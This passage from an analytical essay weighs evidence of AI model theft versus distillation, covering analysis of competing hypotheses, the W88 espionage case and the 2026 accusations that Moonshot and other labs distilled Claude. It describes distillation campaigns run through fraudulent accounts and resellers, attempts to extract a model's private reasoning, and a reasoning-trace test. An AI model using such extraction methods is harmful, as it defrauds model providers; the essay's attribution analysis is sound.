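| Chance of a positive test under distillation | 30% to 0.1% | No effect | 37% to 99% |

The prior matters most until the test is run, and then the most important figure is how often the test wrongly flags a distilled model as stolen. The example used a false positive rate of 1%, which is typical for unrelated models. No one has yet measured the rate for distilled models, but if it were 30%, a positive result would leave theft less likely than not.

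Northfield should therefore distill its own model into several others and see how often the test flags them. It has little reason to spend a week debating the style match, which is one of the figures that hardly matter. If independent developers matched Northfield's style 25% of the time instead of 5%, the pre-test probability of theft would change by about a tenth of a percentage point.

Zlotnick conceded that better evidence would help analysts more than any formal method of reasoning. He especially wanted evidence whose probabilities come from statistics rather than opinion. Provenance tests could eventually provide such evidence, but the likelihood ratio for a volunteer's report will probably always be a matter of judgment.

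### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies more often teach analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), a method without explicit probabilities. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Analysts draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. They rate how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, remove evidence that doesn't help distinguish between the hypotheses, and add up the inconsistencies. They judge the hypothesis with the fewest inconsistencies to be the most likely. They then check how much their conclusion depends on a few important pieces of evidence and list future events that could change it.

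Heuer designed the method to stop analysts from choosing a favorite explanation and looking only for evidence that supports it. It would help Northfield in one respect, because analysts are less likely to forget the hypothesis of secret possession when it has its own column in the table.

But ACH would work poorly in the first example. The report, the jump and the style match are all consistent with both theft and distillation, so neither hypothesis would have any inconsistencies. ACH has no step for prior probabilities, so the two would tie even though distillation started out 24 times as likely. Secret possession would also have no inconsistencies, and that would probably remain true whatever Harrow's public model did. Under Bayes' rule, evidence supports secret possession only if that evidence is more probable with a hidden copy than without one, so being compatible with the evidence isn't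 enough.

Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls the method (ACH) "surprisingly effective" and "proven." Experiments have not supported this. In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to use ACH or work however they liked. The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, 12 clues about the man (such as his language and clothing), and the percentage of each tribe that fit each clue.

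The training helped in some ways. Of the 25 analysts who used ACH, 23 considered all 12 clues, compared with 17 of the other 25. Fifteen ACH users checked how much their conclusion depended on their assumptions, compared with one of the others. But three ACH users considered the tribes' population shares, compared with 13 of the others. These shares are the prior probabilities, so the method seems to have discouraged analysts from using the kind of information that keeps theft unlikely in the Harrow example.

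The participants who used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) were no more accurate than the others. Nine of the 25 ACH users chose the most probable tribe, compared with eight of the 24 others who gave an answer. It is hard to blame this entirely on the method, because only five of the ACH users followed its rule of counting only the evidence inconsistent with each hypothesis. Most weighed the evidence for and against each hypothesis, which is closer to Bayes' rule.

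That task involved exact percentages and a prisoner who had taken a truth serum. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used messier evidence, including statements from two human sources graded for reliability and credibility. Their 227 participants were Canadian graduates, not working analysts. The researchers first asked them what probabilities they attached to the grades and to words such as "likely," then compared their conclusions with what Bayes' rule gives for those probabilities. Participants who used ACH did no better than those who didn't. Both groups changed their minds too little in response to the evidence, and the ACH users also tended to treat uninformative evidence as if it favored one side.

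ACH may also make double counting worse. Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier experiment in which ACH users tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent. They did this even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. In an ACH table, two informants who heard the same rumor get two rows, and nothing in the method prompts the analyst to merge them.

Wilcox and Mandel (2024), in *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique*, reviewed six experiments and concluded that ACH has little or no overall benefit and may do harm, though parts of it might be useful. They advise agencies not to make it mandatory. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, still supports ACH and argues that AI makes it easier to carry out, but faster software would not supply the priors that ACH lacks.

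The evidence for teaching people Bayes' rule is mixed. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (Mandel, 2015), 43 analysts gave probability estimates that were more consistent and closer to the rule after brief training. But *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) with a method that broke Bayes' rule into steps, and neither made people more accurate or helped them with correlated evidence. Bayes' rule gives the right answer only when its inputs are right, and people may estimate those inputs no better than they would estimate the answer directly.

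Accuracy did improve considerably when the researchers adjusted each person's probabilities to make them consistent, for example so that they added up to 100%, and then averaged the results across people. Northfield could do the same by asking several analysts to estimate the likelihood ratios separately before they discuss the case. Averaging would reduce their individual errors but not an error they all share. If every analyst mistakes the same recycled rumor for a second source, the average will be wrong too.

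## A past case with both kinds of evidence: China and the W88 warhead

In the 1990s the US government had both kinds of evidence that China had stolen the design of the W88, a small thermonuclear warhead that American submarines carry on their Trident missiles. The behavioral evidence came from Chinese nuclear tests, and the human intelligence came from a volunteer with a secret document. Together they looked decisive, and they led to the imprisonment of a scientist whom prosecutors never charged with espionage. The public record still doesn't show who gave the information away.

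### The tests and the document

China's warheads of the late 1970s were heavy, roughly like American designs from the 1950s. Between 1992 and 1996 China ran a series of nuclear tests, apparently to develop much lighter ones. American analysts began to debate whether it had used stolen designs. This account comes from *PRC Theft of U.S. Thermonuclear Warhead Design Information*, a chapter of the 1999 Cox Report by a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox.

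The committee argued that China could not have made such progress alone, because China had conducted only 45 nuclear tests in more than 30 years, compared with about 1,030 by the United States, 715 by the Soviet Union and 210 by France. This resembles the argument that Harrow had too few chips to train its model, but it is weaker because nobody has a formula for the number of tests a modern warhead needs, whereas analysts can calculate roughly how much computation a model needs. A latecomer may also need fewer tests because it knows from the start that a small warhead can work.

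In 1995 a volunteer approached the CIA outside China with an official Chinese document classified "Secret." It contained design information on the W88 and technical information on five other American warheads. The document reportedly dated from 1988, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a report for Congress last updated in 2006. American weapons designers could compare its contents with the real figures, so they had little need to rely on the volunteer's word.

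The tests suggested that China had a better warhead but didn't show where the design came from. According to the document, American secrets seemed to have reached China, though it gave no sign that anyone had built anything with them. Each source seemed to supply what the other lacked, and the Cox committee wrote that the volunteer's information "definitely confirmed" the suspicions the tests had raised.

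But the document could confirm only that China had the information, not who had supplied it or whether the warheads China tested were based on it. The document and the test data were also not entirely independent. The Congressional Research Service notes that suspicions about the W88 led analysts to re-examine the Chinese tests. If the document influenced how they read ambiguous test data, treating the data as separate support would partly count the document twice.

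### Did China obtain American secrets?

The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the volunteer. This did little to weaken the main claim, although it would normally be a good reason to distrust a source. If the document contained figures that only the US government should have known, whoever wrote it had obtained them. Chinese control even strengthened the claim in one respect, by making it less likely that a rival of China had obtained the figures and planted them.

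It is still unclear why China would reveal a successful theft. The Congressional Research Service lists several theories. Chinese intelligence may have wanted to make the volunteer look credible, show the United States that China's nuclear weapons were good enough to deter it, set off a disruptive hunt for spies, or cast suspicion on Chinese students in America so that they would come home. It may also have revealed the theft by mistake.

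The CIA's conclusion did make the document a poor guide to what else China might have, because it presumably contained only what Chinese intelligence was willing to show. American investigators still concentrated on the W88. By January 1999, more than three years after the document arrived, neither the Energy Department nor the FBI had begun to investigate the loss of information on the other five warheads.

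The Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, had asked a group of experts in 1995 to assess what China had learned. The group, which included weapons designers and representatives of the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, found that China had obtained only a limited amount of classified information. A Justice Department team later reviewed the whole affair and accepted that finding in *The Bellows Report* (2000). The public version of the report leaves out the details of what China had obtained.

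The best answer to the first question is therefore yes, though the public can't tell how much China obtained. In April 1999 the US intelligence agencies said that China had acquired basic design information on several modern American reentry vehicles (the shells that protect warheads on their way down), including the Trident II's. The agencies did not know whether China had any blueprints.

### Did China use them?

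Analysts can use a distant seismometer to estimate the size of an underground nuclear explosion, but not the warhead's weight or the arrangement of its parts. The Cox committee therefore had to combine the estimated explosive power with what it knew about Chinese testing practices and new missiles to conclude that China was developing small warheads. That inference was reasonable, but it revealed little about whose ideas China was using.

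Four scholars at Stanford examined the committee's claims in a December 1999 assessment, *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999). In the chapter on nuclear weapons, the physicist W. K. H. Panofsky wrote that China had tested a device that possibly used principles similar to the W88's. But experts believed the device was larger than the W88, and Panofsky said it was "not even remotely a copy." He found it plausible that China had improved its own design with some American ideas, but extremely improbable that it had reproduced the W88 from partial information.

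China also had its own reasons to want smaller warheads. By the 1980s it worried that its missiles might not survive a first strike. Mobile missiles are harder to find, but they need lighter warheads. Danny Stillman, a former Los Alamos scientist who took part in exchanges with Chinese weapons scientists in the 1990s, argued that China had made important advances without espionage. Chinese scientists told him that they had started work on small warheads in the 1970s but, lacking supercomputers, did not succeed until a test on September 25, 1992.

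The scientists had an obvious interest in taking the credit. The dates are also inconclusive, since a document written in 1988 would have left China four years to use the information before that test.

Some invented figures illustrate how little the tests could add to the evidence that China used American secrets. Suppose China had a 90% chance of testing a small warhead in those years if it was using the secrets, and a 60% chance if it was relying on its own work. The tests would then be only 1.5 times as likely if China was using the secrets. If analysts had started with a 50% probability that it was, the tests would have raised that probability only to 60%.

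The official assessments of 1999 disagreed mainly on this question. The intelligence agencies published theirs first, on April 21. The CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999) concludes that espionage "probably accelerated" China's development of future nuclear weapons. The agencies also said that China had learned from foreign scientists, publications, press leaks, declassified American documents and its own research, and that nobody could determine how much each had contributed. China had not yet deployed any new nuclear weapon as a result.

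The Cox committee released the public version of its report on May 25. The committee said that the thefts covered seven American warheads and had saved China "years of effort and resources," but acknowledged in the same chapter that estimating the effect is complicated "because so much is unknown." It also had little time to study the question. According to the Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*, its staff learned about the W88 only in mid-October 1998, and the committee heard testimony on nuclear espionage at two hearings. It approved the classified version on December 30.

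China denied the accusations on July 15, 1999. It said a country that already had atomic and hydrogen bombs would naturally master more advanced weapons on its own. China would almost certainly have denied the theft whether or not it had happened, so the denial is hardly evidence either way.

The Stanford scholars' criticism is harder to dismiss. They pointed out that the committee had presented no evidence tracing any Chinese weapon to a stolen American design. Nicholas Rostow, the committee's former deputy staff director, replied that almost all of its important findings were based on classified information. The scholars could not see that information, so they may have underestimated the evidence.

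But other people who saw secret evidence still reached more cautious conclusions. A panel of outside experts reviewed the intelligence agencies' full, highly classified assessment. In the CIA's *Introductory Note from the Review Panel* (1999), the experts agreed with the assessment and added that China's weapons program still had "major gaps." The president's intelligence advisory board also sided with the agencies in June, rejecting both the claim that China had nearly duplicated the W88 and the claim that it had learned very little.

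China may well have used some American information, but the available evidence could not show how much it had helped.

### Who gave them away?

The Energy Department had meanwhile begun looking for the source of the leak. It told the FBI about its suspicions in July 1995 and announced on September 25 that it would conduct its own inquiry. The FBI lent it an agent and waited for the result. The Justice Department team thought this was a serious mistake, because finding a spy was the FBI's job. The Energy Department's intelligence office had one investigator and limited legal powers. The investigator later said he had seen the inquiry as a way to get the FBI to open a case.

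The investigators compared a list of people who had worked on the W88 with a list of people who had traveled to China or dealt with Chinese scientists, and Wen Ho Lee stood out. Lee, a Taiwan-born American, wrote software for simulating nuclear explosions. He worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the W88. The FBI had investigated him before, after he telephoned a scientist suspected of giving China secrets about the neutron bomb. The Cox committee says a suspect had emerged by the spring of 1995, while the Justice Department team found Lee's name in Energy Department case records from June. Either way, the Energy Department had a suspect before its formal inquiry began.

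This kind of comparison will usually produce a suspect even when the leak came from somewhere else. Panofsky pointed out that design information on American warheads was spread across the Energy Department's weapons complex, the Defense Department and their contractors. If 12 organizations had the leaked information and each was equally likely to be the source, the chance that it came from Los Alamos would be about 8%. A search of Los Alamos's records would find someone who had worked on the warhead and visited China whether or not the leak came from there, so finding such a person would not raise that 8%.

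*The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry*, by the Justice Department team, describes what went wrong in that inquiry. The inquiry's 41-page report, which reached the FBI on May 28, 1996, listed the department's headquarters and its Albuquerque office among the places that had the information, but the investigators did not properly examine either. Two other sites in the original plan were missing from the final version, including Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles nuclear weapons. The investigators had no authority over the Defense Department or other outside organizations, and they didn't give the FBI a list of those that had received the information.

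The report also misrepresented what the expert group had found, and the FBI never received the group's own, much more limited conclusions. By exaggerating the loss, the department affected the search for suspects. It made the list of possible sources look shorter than it was, because many more people could have leaked a few figures from a design than the complete design.

Successive drafts of the report focused more and more on Lee and his wife, Sylvia, who also worked at Los Alamos. The final version said Lee was the only person identified who had "opportunity, motivation and LEGITIMATE access." The FBI opened a full investigation of the couple, and nobody there questioned how the Energy Department had chosen them until December 1998. A CIA assessment in September 1997 could have alerted the FBI to the mistake about what China had obtained, but the FBI did not act on it.

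Some critics thought investigators had singled Lee out because he was Chinese American, and he later said so too. The Justice Department team found no evidence of racial bias. It concluded that investigators had focused on Lee because they ruled out other people and places too early and because he was already under suspicion.

### The case against Wen Ho Lee

The investigation that followed was slow and badly run. The Attorney General's Review Team's *Introduction, Executive Summary, Mission Statement, Methodology, and Acknowledgments* describes a case that was, for much of the time it was open, the lowest priority in the Albuquerque FBI office's foreign intelligence program. In August 1997 Justice Department lawyers refused to seek a secret surveillance order against Lee. The review team thought the FBI's application had met the legal standard as written. But the application repeated the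 Energy Department's false account of the evidence, so nobody who knew the truth could have submitted it to a court.

The FBI also missed that Lee had copied nuclear weapons files from the laboratory's secure computers. He made one of the most significant copies in 1997, while he was under investigation. The FBI could have searched his work computer at any time from 1994. It had asked the laboratory not to restrict his access to secrets, for fear of alerting him. In August 1997 its director told the Energy Department that the investigation was no longer a reason to leave that access in place, but Lee kept it until December 1998.

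Newspapers began reporting on the W88 in early 1999. On March 5 Lee agreed to a search of his office, which eventually led investigators to the copied files. Two days later, FBI agents trying to get him to confess mentioned electrocution. Los Alamos fired him on March 8.

A grand jury indicted Lee in December on 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information. The review team considered some of the files he had copied among the country's most prized nuclear secrets, while the Congressional Research Service says the information was not classified when he copied it. None of the charges was for espionage or required prosecutors to prove that he had given China anything about the W88.

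Lee spent nine months in solitary confinement without bail. On September 13, 2000, he pleaded guilty to one count, prosecutors dropped the other 58, and the judge apologized to him. In 2006 the government and five news organizations paid $1.6 million to settle his lawsuit over the leak of his name.

The FBI widened its search in April 1999, after deciding that it had focused too narrowly on one laboratory and one man. By October 2000 it was reportedly looking mainly at the Defense Department and its contractors. By then, intelligence agencies had concluded that Chinese spies had obtained more secrets about missiles, including their heat shields, than about nuclear warheads. Nobody appears to have been publicly charged with giving China the W88 information.

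### From warheads to weights

The same three questions would arise if a volunteer gave an American agency a sample of Northfield's weights and said it came from Harrow. A match with the original file would be evidence of theft, even if Harrow or its government had sent the volunteer. The match would not show that Harrow's public model used the weights, or that the technician with the most suspicious travel record had sold them.

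Northfield would have a much better chance of answering the second question than American analysts had with the W88. Those analysts could not examine a Chinese warhead and could only measure the effects of each test from a distance, and China announced a halt to testing in July 1996. Northfield can test Harrow's public model repeatedly, including with better tests as they are invented. It can also let outsiders check the results, which would avoid some of the kind of dispute that the Cox committee and its critics had over evidence only one side had seen.

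Weights also leave better evidence than ideas do. If China learned a principle from an American document and used it in a warhead, the warhead would not necessarily show where the principle came from. A model derived from Northfield's weights, however, may keep recognizable traces of them. The W88 case is therefore a closer match for a rival that only learns methods from stolen weights and trains its own model.

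Testing would not help if Harrow kept the stolen model secret. Harrow would also have much less work to do than China did. The Cox committee acknowledged that China would face "considerable technical challenges" in building an exact replica of the W88, whereas Harrow could run the stolen weights without having to rebuild them.

To find out who took the weights, Northfield should first list every place that had a copy, including cloud companies and other suppliers. It could also prepare for a theft by slightly changing a few unimportant numbers in each copy it sends out, with different changes for each copy. If a stolen sample included some of those numbers, investigators could tell which copy the thief had used before comparing travel records.

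## The 2026 accusations against Moonshot and other Chinese developers

The accusations that American companies and officials made against Chinese AI developers in 2026 were about distillation, not stolen weights, though some officials' wording suggested otherwise. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accusing Moonshot of "stealing proprietary US technology." Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called it "a heist of invaluable American Intellectual Property." Both men were talking about answers that Moonshot had allegedly collected from American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.

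The dispute is still the closest public counterpart to the Harrow case. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a surprisingly strong model. Within two months, the US government had accused the company twice, and outside researchers had tested the model for signs of copying.

### What Anthropic could see

On February 23, five months before K3 appeared, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models. (An exchange is a prompt and the model's answer.) It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

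That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. The similarities between accounts revealed the campaigns. Hundreds of coordinated accounts would together send variations of a single prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

Working out who was behind the accounts was harder. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic linked one campaign to Moonshot by matching request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

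This is good evidence if the match was close, but Anthropic did not publish the data. Outsiders can't tell how many of the 3.4 million exchanges the match covered, or whether some of the staff were using Claude only for their own programming. Anthropic said that the volume and structure of the requests differed from normal use. It also said that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's private reasoning. That is hard to explain as ordinary work, because someone who only wants working code has little use for the reasoning.

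Account records can show what a rival collected but not what it did with the answers. Anthropic came closest to seeing how the answers were used with MiniMax, because it caught that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Many honest customers also switch quickly, so the switch is less telling than the match between the campaign's timing and MiniMax's public product plans.

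If each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges had 2,000 tokens (an assumed figure), they would total about 7 billion tokens. The Harrow model in the earlier example learned from 15 trillion, more than 2,000 times as many. Moonshot therefore can't have got most of K3's training data through the accounts that Anthropic described in February. But a small amount of good data can make a large difference late in training, when developers often use another model's answers to teach a model how to reason or use tools.

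### Was Kimi K3 a capability jump?

Moonshot released K3 on July 16 with 2.8 trillion weights, up from 1 trillion in its K2 line. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that in blind tests by the evaluation company Arena, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding, which produces what users see on a screen. On Artificial Analysis' broader index, K3 came within three points of Fable 5. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* records that its predecessors K2.5 and K2.6 had in turn led the open-weight models on that index. Moonshot was therefore already among the best Chinese developers, and K3 brought it close to the best American ones.

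That gain counts as a capability jump only if it beats a forecast, and a model with nearly three times as many weights should be better. Mowshowitz noted in *On Kimi K3* that K3's preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was exactly on the trend for Chinese models. He also thought K3 did better on benchmarks than in practice. After allowing for this, he was not sure it was much better than anyone should have expected from a model of its size.

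If K3 was on trend, its release is weak evidence of any kind of copying, but it isn't evidence of independence either. US agencies say that Chinese companies have distilled American models since late 2024. If they are right, the trend already includes the gains from distillation, and a company that kept distilling at the same rate would stay on trend.

K3's weaknesses may be more informative. A British government test found it far behind the frontier models at cyber operations, and it also lagged in mathematics. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that both gaps could be signs of distillation. The gaps fit Anthropic's list of what Moonshot had asked Claude about, which included coding, data analysis, computer use and vision, but neither cyber operations nor mathematics. However, they could also mean that Moonshot worked hardest on what its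 customers would pay for, as CNAS pointed out about Chinese models in general.

K3's weak cyber results are a little easier to explain by distillation than by theft of Claude's weights. Anthropic tries to stop customers from using Claude for cyberattacks, so those skills would be hard to distill, but stolen weights would include them.

The Information reported that Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, thought K3 challenged the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. He has a point, because a model that only imitated Fable would struggle to beat it in a blind test. But Moonshot could have learned from Claude's answers and then improved on them with its own training. Mowshowitz thought distillation was clearly part of the explanation but "clearly nothing close to the whole story." The public evidence fits his view better than the view that distillation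 explains everything or nothing.

### "We have information"

Kratsios accused Chinese companies in an April 23 memo. On July 22, in a post on X, he accused Moonshot by name of "large-scale, covert industrial distillation." He wrote "We have information" but didn't publish it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also made a claim about watermarks.

If Bessent meant marks that Anthropic or another developer had added to its models' text, they could be strong evidence of distillation, because a model trained on marked text can pick up the mark. But to judge the claim, outsiders would need to know how often the mark appears in models that were not distilled from that developer's models, and to rule out that K3 learned it from marked text on the web.

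A promise of secret evidence is still some evidence, because a government that has good information about Moonshot is more likely to make one than a government that has none. How much more likely depends on the consequences of a false accusation, and Kratsios had several reasons to make this one even without good information. His government was competing with China over AI, American companies had been complaining for months, and K3 had just embarrassed them. According to Shen, some AI experts dismissed the accusations as "political" and "reckless," and objected that nobody has a copyright on a model's answers. The copyright objection concerns whether distillation is theft, not whether Moonshot did it.

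China's Commerce Ministry said that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET, Toner's center at Georgetown, translated the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* and notes in its introduction that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while also arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries. As with the W88, China would almost certainly have denied the accusation whether or not it was true. The ministry did support its denial with the facts that Chinese companies had released their models very soon after the American ones and that some Chinese models already had world-leading abilities.

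### Fifteen days

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, also made the argument about timing. He wrote that Fable had become public on July 1 and K3 had launched on July 15 (others give July 16), and added, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." Two American AI researchers, Braden Hancock and Nathan Lambert, likewise objected that Fable had been widely available for only weeks.

Xian's starting date was Fable's return, not its first release. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Bartak (2026), in *Kimi K3 vs Fable 5*, also counted 19 days without Fable. Moonshot could have collected Fable's answers before June 12 and kept working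 with them while the model was unavailable.

Nobody could train a model with 2.8 trillion weights from scratch in 15 days, but a final round of training on Fable's answers would be much faster. If Moonshot had a billion tokens of those answers, the training would take about 1.7 × 10²² operations (6 × 2.8 trillion × 1 billion), even if K3 used all its weights on every token, which models of this size normally don't. A thousand chips of the kind in the Harrow example would finish in about 12 hours. Moonshot would also have had to collect the answers, check them and test the result, but MiniMax had shown that a campaign can switch to a new model within a day.

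So Fable could have contributed to K3, but it's unlikely to be the main reason K3 was good. Mowshowitz guessed that the distillation was "likely largely from Fable," which is hard to reconcile with the dates unless most of the distillation happened in a late round of training.

The objection is much weaker against the broader claim that Moonshot distilled any Claude model. Anthropic had attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot by February, nearly five months before K3's release, and these could not have depended on access to Fable in July. The three US agencies later dated Moonshot's collection from Claude and GPT models to mid-2025. The officials made their accusation easier to answer by emphasizing Fable, and Xian's reply did not address the earlier models.

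### A test for traces of Claude

In August, outside researchers Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) published a behavioral test of K3 in an appendix to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*. They checked whether a little of the private reasoning that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 writes before it answers a question would make other models answer more like Opus.

They used 30 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts. Half were on science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) and half on other subjects. For each question, the researchers did the following:

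1. They put the first 1% of Opus's reasoning at the start of K3's own reasoning.
2. They let K3 write the rest of its reasoning and its whole answer.
3. They counted the words and short phrases that K3's answer shared with the first 100 tokens of Opus's answer.
4. They compared the result with answers that K3 had written without the borrowed opening.

Because a model's answers vary, the researchers drew batches of 1, 10, 50 and 100 answers, took the closest match from each batch and averaged the four scores. They repeated the test on another openly available model, Inkling, as a control. To see whether K3 would imitate any model, they also gave it openings from Inkling's reasoning and measured how much its answers overlapped with Inkling's.

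| Model tested | Source of the opening | Questions | Overlap without the opening | Overlap with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | STEM | 0.160 | 0.305 | +0.15 |
| Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | Other | 0.203 | 0.289 | +0.09 |
| Inkling | Opus 4.8 | STEM | 0.205 | 0.217 | +0.01 |
| Inkling | Opus 4.8 | Other | 0.239 | 0.241 | +0.002 |
| Kimi K3 | Inkling | STEM | 0.337 | 0.359 | +0.02 |
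| Kimi K3 | Inkling | Other | 0.263 | 0.272 | +0.01 |

When given Opus's opening, K3 moved toward Opus's answers on 29 of the 30 questions. The p-values were about 0.00002 for the STEM questions and 0.000006 for the rest, so chance is a poor explanation. Inkling barely changed when given the same opening, so the opening was not simply a useful hint that would push any model toward the same answer. K3 also barely changed when given Inkling's opening.

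In the table, K3's answers without the opening were *less* like Opus's than Inkling's were. An investigator who compared only ordinary answers would have suspected the wrong model. Perhaps Moonshot trained K3 to write in its own style and the opening brought back an older one. But K3's score also had more room to rise because it started lower, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

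Panfilov and colleagues also measured how well models predict text from Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did much better than Inkling and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. K3's size may be part of the reason, since larger models predict most text better. In another test, an opening from Opus made the reasoning of K3 and GLM-5.2 more like Opus's, but Inkling and an older DeepSeek model, V3.1, showed no comparable change.

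The researchers say their analysis "cannot causally establish distillation." They used few questions, their samples of Opus's reasoning may contain errors, and they ran the models through services whose settings they did not control. They also used too few controls. Even if 30% of models that had never seen Claude's answers reacted as K3 did, a single control would show no reaction 70% of the time. The experiment would be more convincing with twenty controls, including some models deliberately trained on Opus's answers and some deliberately kept from seeing them.

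Even a perfect version of the experiment would not show how K3 learned Opus's style. Moonshot may have collected Claude's answers through fraudulent accounts, or K3 may have learned from Claude's writing on the public web or from another company's distilled model. Panfilov and colleagues also tested for Opus and not for Fable, so their result does not support the part of the accusation that Xian had mocked. A model built from Claude's weights would probably react to Claude's reasoning too. The experiment makes it more likely that K3 had some contact with Claude's answers, but it barely helps distinguish distillation from theft.

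### The September advisory and where its evidence came from

On September 8 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued their advisory naming six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It is much more specific than Kratsios's statement. According to Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies listed the models that each company had gone after and described how it disguised its requests. They said that Moonshot had taken millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models for its Kimi line, and that Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026. (They also attacked DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure.)

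Anthropic accused Moonshot in February, Kratsios did so in July, and the agencies followed in September, with a second Anthropic report about two days after their advisory. These accusations may not be independent evidence, because Anthropic's records may lie behind all of them. In February the company said it was sharing technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. In its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), it again said it had shared intelligence with the authorities where appropriate.

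The wording also hints at a connection. Anthropic wrote of "industrial-scale campaigns" in February, Lawfare quotes the same phrase from the April memo, and the agencies put "Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns" in the title of their advisory. This shows at most that officials had read Anthropic's post, which they would have done even if they had excellent sources of their own.

Whether the accusations are independent can greatly change the strength of the evidence. Suppose an analyst started with even odds that Moonshot had distilled Claude, and thought Anthropic's February post was ten times as probable if it had. The probability would rise to 91%. If she then treated the three later accusations as independent and gave each a likelihood ratio of 5, she would reach 99.9%. But if all three relied on the records behind the February post, she should have stayed at 91%, and any mistake Anthropic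 made in connecting the accounts to Moonshot would affect all four accusations. These figures are invented, and the later accusations probably fall somewhere between full independence and complete reliance on Anthropic's records.

There are reasons to think the agencies had more than Anthropic's records. They named GPT, Gemini and Grok models as targets, and Anthropic has no logs for those. OpenAI and Google had both reported distillation attacks in February. Google described one that used 100,000 queries, and Axios noted that OpenAI had also blamed Chinese companies. If OpenAI identified Moonshot from its own records without help, it is a second source for the attribution. If it found only some network addresses that Anthropic had already labeled as Moonshot's, it confirmed the activity but not who was behind it. Anthropic said that industry partners had corroborated some of its attributions,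 but did not say in which of these ways.

The lists of companies also differ. Anthropic's September report described attacks by seven Chinese labs, including Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The agencies did not name Xiaomi. They may have had different evidence, a higher standard for naming a company, or an earlier version of the same evidence.

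Adding the nearly 200 million exchanges in Anthropic's September report to the 16 million in its February disclosure may count some of them twice. The September report covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, a period that includes the February disclosure.

Two of the agencies' claims go beyond what a developer's records could show. According to CyberScoop, they wrote that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, and CyberInsider reported that they believed the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Anthropic can count requests but can't see how important the answers were inside Moonshot or what officials in Beijing knew. The agencies must have either inferred these things or learned them from intercepts or human sources, and the public can't tell which. These are also the claims that the other evidence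 supports least. K3's strong coding results and its place on the Chinese trend would fit heavy distillation, but they would fit distillation as a useful supplement equally well.

Though small, the experiment by Panfilov and colleagues is probably the best independent support for the accusation. The dispute over K3 may have prompted it, but its count of the words K3 shared with Opus did not depend on account records or official statements. The results also match the accusations fairly well. K3 and GLM-5.2, whose developers had allegedly collected a great deal from Claude, reacted to Opus's reasoning, while Inkling did not. DeepSeek's V3.1 did not react either, though the agencies accused DeepSeek too. That may be because V3.1 is older, or because DeepSeek had collected much less by Anthropic's count.

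The public evidence makes it likely that Moonshot trained on some of Claude's answers, but gives much less indication of how much K3 gained from them. Whether that evidence justified a public accusation is a separate question. Moonshot could resolve much of the uncertainty by showing independent auditors its training data, and Anthropic could do the same by showing them a sample of its account records.

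### What the dispute reveals about stolen weights

After releasing K3 as a service, Moonshot published the model's weights. Anthropic can compare them directly with Claude's, without relying on style or account records. As of early December, Anthropic appears not to have announced a match. It might keep one quiet during an investigation, but if the weights were stolen, Moonshot took an enormous risk by giving Anthropic the evidence. K3 is therefore very unlikely to derive from Claude's weights.

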